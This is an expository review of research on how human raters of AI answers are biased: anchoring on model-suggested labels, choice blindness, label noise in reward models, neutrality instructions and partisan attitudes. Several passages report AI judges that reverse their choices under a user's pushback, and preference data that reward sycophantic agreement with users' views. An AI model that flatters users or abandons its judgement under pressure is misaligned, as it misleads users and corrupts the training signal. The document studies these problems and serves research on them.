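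*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed a contrast effect in their own ratings, giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that came after several highly subjective ones. This is only one person's impression, though, and the translation scores moved in the opposite direction.

### The labels and layout of the scale

Eiser's reversed labels showed that the words at the ends of a scale can change how polarized people's ratings are. The layout of the labels can also affect ratings. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had people label the same tweets under five layouts. One put hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, and the others split them across two screens or two passes through the batch. Beck and colleagues estimated from these data that, at the start of a batch, people called about 28% of tweets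 hateful with the single screen and 35% when they had first gone through the whole batch marking offensive language. Kern, Eckman and colleagues also found that the layout affected the models they trained on the labels.

It isn't clear that anchoring explains the seven points, because splitting a question in two also changes how much attention each half gets. The starting position of a slider is a purer anchor. In the translation task, the slider began at the midpoint of the scale, a value shown to raters like the number on the wheel, but the study had no other starting position to compare it with. Worked examples in rating guidelines may also act as anchors. If the sample answer for a score of 7 is extraordinarily good, raters may lower ordinary good answers to a 4, much as Sherif's students lowered their ratings when they had to call a very heavy weight a 6.

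### Labels suggested by a model

To save time, many projects have a program label each item first and ask people to correct it. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how this affects grammatical labels, using two parsers (programs that work out a sentence's structure), Turbo and RBG. Five MIT students with months of training worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an annotation from scratch, a second corrected it, and two others each corrected one parser's output. The correctors did not know where each annotation came from. This gave the researchers three answer keys for the same sentences, and they scored both parsers against all three.

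| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A human's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each outscored the other against the key made by correcting its own output. Each also scored higher against the key made from the other's output than against the human key, because the parsers differed from the human key in some of the same ways and the correctors left those differences in place.

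The suggestions could have improved the keys by catching human mistakes, so the fifth student ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing their sources. When the versions disagreed about which word another word depends on, the student preferred the human key to Turbo's in 64% of cases and to RBG's in 61%. The anchored labels were therefore somewhat worse, even though the annotators were trained and the task has detailed rules.

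The pull can be much stronger with subjective labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people tag excerpts from recorded conversations, most of them about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York, with themes such as mistrust or wanting to get back to normal. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. These majority tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked without help, and by 81% to 87%, depending on the display, when they could see GPT-4's tags. The pattern held when people were told that the suggestions came from AI. Agreement among all five people rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggested tags in advance.

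The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human tags with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. The content of the tags changed too, with "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts in the unaided version and 19 in the assisted one. That difference would give a health department a rather different picture of why people get vaccinated.

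Some of this may be improvement, since GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had missed. We can't tell without an independent answer key or a blind judge of the kind Berzak and colleagues used. As with the one-sided pool of raters, higher agreement alone doesn't show improvement.

Raters may also accept a suggestion without believing it, because correcting it takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right one for every error they flagged, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

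### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

In choice blindness experiments, researchers present the suggested judgement as the person's own. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many explained in detail why they liked a face they had rejected.

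Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to AI preference data. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of AI answers from the dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues had released. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

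The workers' written reasons make this look less like blindness. In 69 cases, the reason fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). The worker clearly praised the substituted answer in only 42 cases (21%). In one of these, the worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised a substituted answer that called Lucifer a planet as specific and accurate.

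Wu argues that people who notice a swap and say nothing corrupt the training signal as much as those who don't notice. But ordinary data collection records the choice before anyone asks for a reason, and nobody swaps it. The experiment's page also showed only one answer, whereas professional tools often keep both in view. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on raters' explanations, and on any procedure that asks them to confirm earlier labels, than on their original choices. Wu also reports that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, which is more worrying for the choices themselves.

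The second experiment tested fifteen language models as judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then calmly referred to the other answer as the model's choice. Nine models accepted the switch at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. This test is easier than the human one because a model can look up its earlier reply in the conversation. When that reply contained only the choice and no reasons, four models did significantly worse, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six still made almost no errors.

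Open disagreement changed models' choices far more often than misattribution did. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model reversed its choice 91.4% of the time. That median covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled this condition for two others.

For the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on the same dataset after randomly swapping the winner and loser in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. One model had 86 million parameters and the other had two billion. Wu measured how far, on average, each model scored the better answer above the worse one on test pairs with no swaps. This gap halved when about 16.3% of the training pairs were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger.

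Accuracy, the usual check, only counts how often the better answer scores higher, and it hardly moved. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If raters pick A with probability p and a share s of the labels is swapped, the data show A winning with probability

(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

When p is 73% and s is 30%, this comes to 59%. The fitted lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.37, but A is still ahead, so the pair still counts as correct.

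With 10% of labels swapped, the score gaps between answers shrank, and the reward model also reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs. If the gaps had only shrunk in proportion, a policy could still have learned which answers are better. Accuracy barely changed because nearly as many rankings went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of the reversals may come from retraining, which can reverse close rankings even on clean data. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than swapping those of the 30% with the largest, so anchors could be especially harmful if they mostly affect close calls.

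Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on clean labels. With half the labels swapped, the model's picks from 64 answers were no better than random answers. This was inevitable, because labels that are half wrong contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would mistakenly see steady progress.

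A suggested label biases every rater in the same direction, unlike these random swaps. The experiment doesn't show how much of this kind of error a reward model would learn, or what share of real labels is wrong.

### When a task anchor meets an attitude

Raters with strong views may respond to some suggested labels and not others. Social judgment theory implies that people will move toward a suggestion within their latitude of acceptance and resist one outside it. A suggestion above the raters' average could therefore lower that average. Suppose that, unaided, a supporter of gun control would rate an answer 6 out of 7 for helpfulness and an opponent would rate it 3, for an average of 4.5. The screen suggests 5. The supporter finds that reasonable and moves halfway, to 5.5, while the opponent finds it absurd and stays at 3, so the average falls to 4.25.

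Research on numerical anchors gives some reason to doubt this, since even an anchor of 140 raised estimates of Gandhi's age. But few people have a personal stake in Gandhi's age. Choice blindness experiments on moral questions are more relevant. People in those experiments noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, compared with 9% when they were judging AI answers. Perhaps people notice changes to their own convictions more readily than changes to their opinion of a stranger's text, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. People who missed a swap on a moral question also often went on to defend the opposite of their own view.

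Nobody appears to have tested the combination on AI answers. Beck and colleagues came nearest in their emissions study, because they measured people's attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts did. However, the figures had right answers, and the attitudes were about the source of the suggestions rather than their subject. Schroeder and colleagues asked their annotators about political orientation, and some of their tags were about vaccine hesitancy, but their main analysis doesn't compare annotators by politics. A proper test would record each rater's own position first, then suggest labels at random distances from it and leave some answers without a suggestion.

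## Whether telling raters to be neutral works

A neutrality instruction asks raters to set aside their own views, such as those on gun control, and judge impartially. A developer can't remove these views the way they can remove a suggested label from the screen.

### What developers tell raters

In February 2023, OpenAI said that under its guidelines the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers "should not favor any political group", and that any political bias that emerged anyway was a bug. It also released an extract from the guidelines, dated July 2022. According to the extract, answers on controversial topics should offer to describe the views of different people and movements, without siding with a party or judging one group to be good or bad.

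Other researchers have asked raters for something closer to a personal preference. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. In borderline cases, the labellers had to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. A labeller who opposes gun control can answer that question honestly and still choose the answer that fits his politics. That year, Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

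OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. It says that models should take an objective point of view by default, and OpenAI said that the people who supply human feedback would use it as a guideline. Under the February 2025 version, models should also present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

These documents mostly describe what a neutral answer looks like. They give raters less help keeping their own opinions out of their judgements. Raters with opposing views may also disagree about whether an answer fits the description.

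### Students who were asked to be even-handed

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, repeatedly asked people to be objective and then measured how much their attitudes still affected their ratings. The 262 participants in the two studies were students in introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University. Each student answered questions about either affirmative action or gun control, then rated the strength of eight arguments on that issue, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The arguments came from political parties and campaign groups, such as the National Rifle Association, and the researchers edited them to be similarly complex.

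Students received instructions to "set their feelings aside", rate the arguments fairly and be as objective as possible. They also learned that they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which gave them a reason to understand both sides.

The students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge subtracted each student's ratings of the con arguments from their ratings of the pro arguments and rescaled the difference to run from 0 to 1. They then estimated how much this score rises from the most hostile attitude to the most favourable. A rise of zero would mean that attitudes made no difference.

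| Study and issue | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest attitudes | Strongest attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, affirmative action | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Study 1, gun control | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Study 2, affirmative action | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Study 2, gun control | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

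Knowledge means the score on 17 factual questions about politics, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. The most knowledgeable students showed a clear effect in every row. On affirmative action, students with weak attitudes showed almost none, and the −0.23 among the least knowledgeable is too imprecise to count as a reversal. The gun control results are less consistent. In the first study, the least knowledgeable students were as biased as the most knowledgeable, and in the second, the strength of students' attitudes made hardly any difference. Each subgroup had only 17 to 24 people, so the exact gaps between them don't mean much.

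The computer also recorded how long students spent on each argument. On average they spent one or two seconds longer on opposing arguments, a difference just short of statistical significance. Knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes spent 25% to 50% longer on them. In the second study, students also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. Opposing arguments drew more thoughts, and nearly all of them were critical. The researchers had asked students to concentrate on what made each argument weak or strong, but many wrote only that they liked or disliked it.

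In a separate task, Taber and Lodge again asked students to be even-handed and let them open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable students took 70% to 75% of their arguments from their own side. Raters who look up an answer's claims also choose their sources, so asking them to check the facts carefully could give partisan raters more material against the answers they dislike.

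Every student was asked to be fair, so these studies can't show how much the request helped. The bias might have been twice as large without it. But the studies do show that a lot of bias remained despite a clear and repeated request, especially among well-informed people, whom a developer might want as raters for political questions.

Taber and Lodge acknowledge that one could replace the word "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. A person who has thought hard about an issue may have good reason to trust that thinking over a campaign group's latest argument. This is close to the Bayesian defence of the death-penalty ratings. Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes before and after the tasks and found that the most knowledgeable students mostly became more extreme. That finding is more contested, because Guess and Coppock later found that people moved towards the evidence whatever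 their starting view.

### A goal and a strategy

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the death-penalty experiment that Lord and Lepper had run with Lee Ross in 1979. They proposed that people misjudge evidence because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, making people consider those possibilities should help more than asking them to be fair.

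In *How to overcome bias*, the psychologist Tom Stafford gives the wording of both instructions. One group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. Another group was told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same high or low ratings "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue".

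People who tried to be fair showed the same bias as the 1979 participants. People who considered the opposite did not rate the studies that agreed with them more highly, and their views did not become more extreme.

The second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. People asked to find out whether a stranger is an extrovert tend to ask questions that would make almost anyone sound like one, such as how the stranger would liven up a party. The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite in two ways, by telling them to and by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than asking people to be fair and unbiased did.

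The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Stafford writes that the strategy completely overcame the bias, while Lord and colleagues claim only a "greater corrective effect" in their summary. They had about 150 participants across both experiments, which leaves few people for each instruction. In groups that small, a modest bias can remain without showing up in the averages.

Participants often try to give researchers what they want, and a request to be unbiased makes it very obvious what that is. If people had only been trying to please, that request should have worked at least as well as the other instruction, but it didn't, so the result is harder to dismiss.

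Telling raters to be neutral mainly helps those who can tell how biased they are. When raters mark down an answer they disagree with for having thin evidence, they feel they are judging the evidence rather than taking sides. Taber and Lodge argue that people try hard to be fair-minded and are largely unaware of how much their attitudes affect them. If asked to be more careful, such raters may examine the answer they dislike even more closely.

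Considering the opposite gives the rater a second judgement to compare with the first. Suppose an opponent of gun control reads an answer that recommends licences and cites a single study from one state. He gives the answer 3 out of 7 because one study is weak evidence. He then imagines that the same study had found no benefit from licences. If he would have accepted that study without complaint, the number of studies was not his real reason for the low score.

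A similar exercise reduces the effect of numerical anchors. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested experts in a real-world setting and found that a suggested value influenced them less when they listed arguments against it. They think this happens because the exercise brings contrary knowledge to mind, but that explanation is less certain than the result because there are doubts about their theory of anchoring.

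Raters told to consider the opposite are meant to judge a study's methods the same way whatever its result. This is a mistake when the result contradicts well-established facts, as with a study reporting that cigarettes prevent lung cancer. The strategy is better suited to disagreements about values, and to features such as whether an answer describes each side's case accurately.

The timing of the instruction may matter too. *Mitigating Jurors' Racial Biases* (Ingriselli, 2015) reports an experiment in which mock jurors gave lower judgements of guilt when they got debiasing instructions before the evidence than when they got them after it. Lower judgements of guilt are not necessarily less biased, since jurors could have become more lenient towards every defendant. But if attitudes affect how people read, as Taber and Lodge's reading times suggest, an instruction given after the reading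 can do less to reduce bias. Similarly, a rater who read the guidelines weeks ago may not have them in mind when reading responses.

### Correcting too much

A neutrality instruction can also cause raters to overcorrect, because people who suspect a bias in themselves may adjust for it without knowing how large it is.

*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) showed how easily an influence can change direction. Students first took what they thought was a hearing test. They heard ten tones, each with a word before and after it, marked each tone as high or low, and wrote down the word that came before it. Among the words they wrote down, some students had four that meant something like "friendly" or "helpful", and the others had four that meant something like "dishonourable". All the students then searched a list of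 104 numbers for those divisible by seven, to separate the words from the next part of the study.

Finally, they heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant with access to the faculty's desks. His roommate had failed an exam and was afraid of failing again, so Thomas gave him some of the exam questions. This was both helpful and dishonest, so the earlier words could affect what students thought of him. Before the story, half the students had answered four questions about the tone test, including whether they remembered which adjectives went with high tones. These questions reminded them of the words without mentioning that the words might influence them.

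The 81 students in the analysis rated how likeable Thomas was on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers here meaning more likeable:

| | After friendly words | After dishonest words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Ratings moved towards the words without a reminder (assimilation) and away from them with one (contrast). Ratings of Thomas as helpful or dishonest followed the same pattern. The researchers had not predicted a full reversal. They suggest that the reminded students noticed a possible influence and overcorrected for it, though the experiment didn't measure whether the students meant to correct their ratings.

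The students also described Thomas in their own words, and two judges rated how positive the descriptions were. The reminder removed the effect on these descriptions without reversing it, so the overcorrection appeared only in the students' numerical ratings.

Strack and colleagues describe two ways to correct a judgement. People can make the judgement again using only information that the unwanted influence has not affected, or they can keep their original impression and adjust their response. To adjust it, they must guess the direction and size of the influence. Adjusting the response also leaves the impression unchanged, so the influence can still affect other judgements about the person being judged.

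This distinction applies to ratings of AI answers. A supporter of gun control reads an answer that recommends licences and thinks it deserves a 6 for helpfulness. She remembers the neutrality instruction, suspects that her politics raised the score, and records a 4, when a rater with no opinion on guns would have given it a 5. She may not adjust her scores for accuracy and tone, which would then still be too high. Checking the answer's sources would be a better correction because it could change her view of the answer as well as her score.

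The same thing can happen in a pairwise judgement. Suppose she compares this answer with an equally good one that recommends only stricter enforcement, and that her attitude adds b to the difference d in the Bradley–Terry formula. If she subtracts a correction c, then

d = b − c

When b is 1 and she makes no correction, she picks the answer recommending licences 73% of the time. A correction of 0.5 lowers this to 62%, and a correction of 1 lowers it to 50%. A correction of 1.5 lowers it to 38%, so she favours the side she disagrees with.

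The effect on a whole pool of raters depends on which of them correct their judgements. Strack and colleagues describe a courtroom study by Shaffer and Case, in which some mock jurors read information implying that the defendant was gay. Highly dogmatic jurors' ratings did not change. Less dogmatic jurors judged him more leniently than a heterosexual defendant, presumably because they worried about being prejudiced.

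Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool of AI raters has equal numbers of supporters and opponents of gun control. Without any instruction, supporters pick the answer recommending licences 73% of the time and opponents pick it 27% of the time, for an average of 50%. If a neutrality instruction makes supporters correct by 1.5 in log-odds but doesn't change the opponents' ratings, the supporters' rate falls to 38% and the average to about 32%. The instruction has biased a balanced pool, even though the supporters could truthfully say they were following it. A developer therefore shouldn't judge an instruction by whether raters say they are following it.

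People may also correct more for harshness than for leniency. In the story about Thomas, the reminder raised his rating by 2 points after dishonest words and lowered it by only 0.5 after friendly ones. Strack and colleagues cite other studies with the same asymmetry. In one, jurors who learned that a piece of incriminating evidence was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. If raters behave similarly, a neutrality instruction may make them more generous to the opposing side's answers without making them any stricter with their own side's.

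People also correct for contrast, not just assimilation. Petty and Wegener (1993) studied these corrections in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioning the assumption that people correct only for assimilation. A rater who knows that an excellent answer makes the next one look worse might add a point to the next one. Whether that makes the score more accurate depends on whether the contrast actually affected the rater's judgement.

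### Training raters to follow a rule

Telling people how to choose can work when the rule is clear. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the formula a training program assumes.

Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, after learning the value of everything on the map. In one example, each move loses a point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. Two paths can sensibly be compared by partial return, which favours the one that has collected more points so far, or by regret, which favours the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. A detour for coins can therefore beat a direct route under partial return but lose to it under regret.

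In the first experiment, 124 people compared paths. Some saw each path's partial return or regret, with no instruction to use it. Their choices fitted a rule based on that measure better than the control group's did. This is mainly a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate such numbers would not need raters.

The second experiment had ten people in each group. The researchers taught two of the groups to calculate and use one of the statistics, and let them practise with feedback. Both groups' choices then fitted their rule better than the choices of people without this training. The researchers also reworded the question to suit each rule, so the improvement may not come from the training alone.

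Getting people to follow a rule more closely did not always produce a better trained system. Training them to use regret led to reward functions that more often produced near-optimal behaviour, while training them to use partial return led to comparatively poor reward functions, even though people followed the rule.

The training also transferred unevenly. When people learned a rule on the delivery map and then judged paths in a new game with a spaceship, those taught partial return still followed it more than the control group did, but those taught regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and the researchers suspect that learning a harder rule and then a new game had tired them out. Changing only the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant for some rules in some settings.

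These results do not show that people can set their politics aside. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately left participants' values alone and changed how they used them. Participants had only just learned what a coin was worth, and nothing in their lives depended on it. A neutrality instruction asks raters to ignore something they already care about, and gives them no statistic to calculate instead.

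Raters are also harder to correct when they judge neutrality. On the delivery map, a trainer can work out which path wins under each rule and correct anyone who gets it wrong, but with two answers about abortion, the trainer can only compare the rater's choice with someone else's opinion of what is neutral. Practice could make the raters more consistent while teaching them all the trainer's slant.

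Training is more promising for the parts of neutrality that people can check. A developer could teach raters to mark whether each factual claim has a source, or whether an answer includes the main argument on each side, and could test them on examples prepared by people who disagree about the issue. Raters would still have to decide how much each part counts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Buyl and colleagues showing that annotators have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often interpret them differently.

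They also cite Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their judgements when they believe the judgements will train an AI system. Some people override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they think it should have. A rater who learns that millions of people will use the finished chatbot might therefore try harder to be neutral, or might treat each choice as a chance to promote a good cause.

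### Testing an instruction on AI raters

None of these experiments tested a neutrality instruction on raters choosing between AI answers to political questions. A direct test would first record each rater's own position, then randomly assign raters to receive no instruction, a request to be fair, or a request to consider the opposite. Every rater would compare pairs of equally good answers that take different sides. Some other pairs should contain one clearly better answer, to catch raters who choose the worse one to look impartial.

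The test would need separate results for supporters and opponents. If the two groups start at 73% and 27%, a successful instruction should bring both close to 50%. An average of 50% across the two groups would not show that the instruction worked, because the average starts at 50% and would still be 50% if both groups overcorrected and swapped places.

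## What AI preference data show about raters' attitudes

Preference data rarely include raters' attitudes. The most direct evidence of how attitudes affect ratings therefore comes from a related task, in which people label posts as offensive or harmless to provide training data for filters.

### Beliefs that predict which posts seem offensive

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing (one asked "Where is white history month?"), five used African American English, and five contained swear words. The researchers did not define "offensive" or "racist" because they wanted participants' own impressions. Participants then answered questions about their background, their politics and seven beliefs or traits. The table shows how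 these answers correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts.

| What the questions measured | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
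| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Participants' racist beliefs accounted for about 33% of the variation in how racist they found these posts, and their political leaning for about 19%. Their race mattered much less. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 on average, and white participants rated it 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

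The questions about racist beliefs covered denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. People who scored high on these questions were therefore probably judging opinions close to their own. They may have found the posts milder than other people did, as social judgment theory implies for statements in the latitude of acceptance. Or they may have seen the posts much as others did but avoided calling them "racist" because they shared the opinions, as Eiser's account would predict for a disapproving label.

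Conservatives and people with more racist beliefs were less likely to call the anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call the posts in African American English toxic, so a general reluctance to give high ratings can't explain these results. However, participants answered the belief questions after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit the ratings they had just given.

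A second study, closer to ordinary data collection, had 173 people label 571 posts. Each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Support for unrestricted offensive speech no longer clearly predicted how offensive participants found the posts, perhaps because the researchers had cut each set of questions to one.

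Sap and colleagues also compared the human ratings with scores from Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs more closely than other people's. This doesn't show that such people labelled its training data, since a detector that mainly reacts to swear words would also miss politely worded prejudice.

### Agreement with the user

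Where preference data don't include the rater's views, the prompt may still contain the user's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer answers that match those views. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues released. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were, and whether they matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. The researchers then predicted people's choices with the Bradley–Terry curve, using

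d = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is that feature's weight in people's choices. This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would beat an otherwise similar one at most about 56% of the time. This modest effect is an average over many kinds of agreement, and agreeing with someone about abortion may matter more than agreeing about a recipe.

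The result is evidence about raters' attitudes only if raters shared the views in the prompts. If a worker states their own opinion in a prompt and then chooses between the answers, an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the HH-RLHF workers as choosing "as if they had written the requests". A rater playing a part might choose the answer that would please the user, whatever the rater thinks of it. It is unclear how often the opinions in these prompts were the workers' own, since even someone who wrote the prompt may have made up an opinion to start the conversation.

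Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used two other datasets to test the claim that people prefer agreeable answers. One comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public write prompts and vote on the answers, so the user and the rater are the same person. The other, Community Alignment, contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture a range of values. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with a claim in the prompt, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of the 299 answers checked.

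In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. The table shows this gap for each dataset and for several kinds of claim.

| Claim in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
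| Valid, factual | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested, factual | 9.8 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is harmless, because when the user's claim is true, an answer that agrees with it is normally better. The gaps in favour of agreement are among the larger ones for valid factual claims.

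On moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreeable answers even when the grader judged the claim invalid. The HH-RLHF workers did so only slightly, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answers. We would expect this pattern if people reward agreement most when the opinion is their own. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

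The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. If the user is the rater, this fits the idea that people who are more involved in an issue punish opposition more.

### What people say they want and what they reward

PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) links each rating to information about the person who gave it. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the user and the rater are the same person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of the PRISM ratings, from 1,396 people living in 35 countries.

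Participants first described themselves and rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of an AI answer were to them. They then had up to seven conversations, some about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial topic. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Finally, they said how well their top-rated answer did on seven of the qualities and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

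In the opening survey, people rated reflecting their own values or culture as the least important quality in an answer, with an average of 54, compared with 89 for being factual and 90 for being helpful. When they explained their actual choices, values rose to 67, the only increase among the seven qualities, while factuality fell to 79 and helpfulness to 83. People may therefore underestimate how much they reward agreement with their own values.

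Part of the rise may come from the survey's design, which let participants mark a quality as not applicable to a choice. They did so for values in 21% of the unguided conversations, which removed many cases where values presumably did not matter. Participants also explained their choices after making them, and the choice blindness experiments give some reason to doubt such explanations.

On controversial topics, people rewarded length more and penalised refusals less. Across all conversations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, and this advantage was 1.7 points larger on controversial topics. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers, normally about 2.1 points, was 1.2 points smaller on these topics. People also tended to think longer answers covered more viewpoints, so some of the reward for length may be a reward for apparent balance.

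PRISM can't show whether people favoured answers on their own side of these controversies, because its survey recorded their background and general priorities but not their positions on particular issues. To find out, someone would have to work out each participant's position from the conversation and then judge which answers agreed with it.

Chen and colleagues used the survey to test whether people reward the qualities they say they care about. When the researchers measured qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words as a rough measure of how factual an answer was, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward it noticeably more. But these people did give higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. A rater who asks for facts may therefore really value answers that seem factual, and longer answers tended to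 seem more factual.

Participants' backgrounds were poor predictors of their choices. A model given no information about the rater predicted the preferred answer in 65.8% of pairs, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered this by 0.55 percentage points. The most useful personal information, comments from a participant's other conversations, raised it by only 0.13 percentage points. This agrees with Sap and colleagues' finding that race predicted ratings much less well than beliefs did. Attitudes may still matter, because nobody measured attitudes to the issues, and their effect on a few contested pairs could disappear in an average over all conversations.

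### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between raters may come from people who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in the PRISM dataset for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In their main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, so it is hard to say how common inconsistency is.

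In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the person has no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

But PRISM participants scored answers side by side, so some of the inconsistency could come from contrast with better or worse answers, even in people with a stable opinion of greetings.

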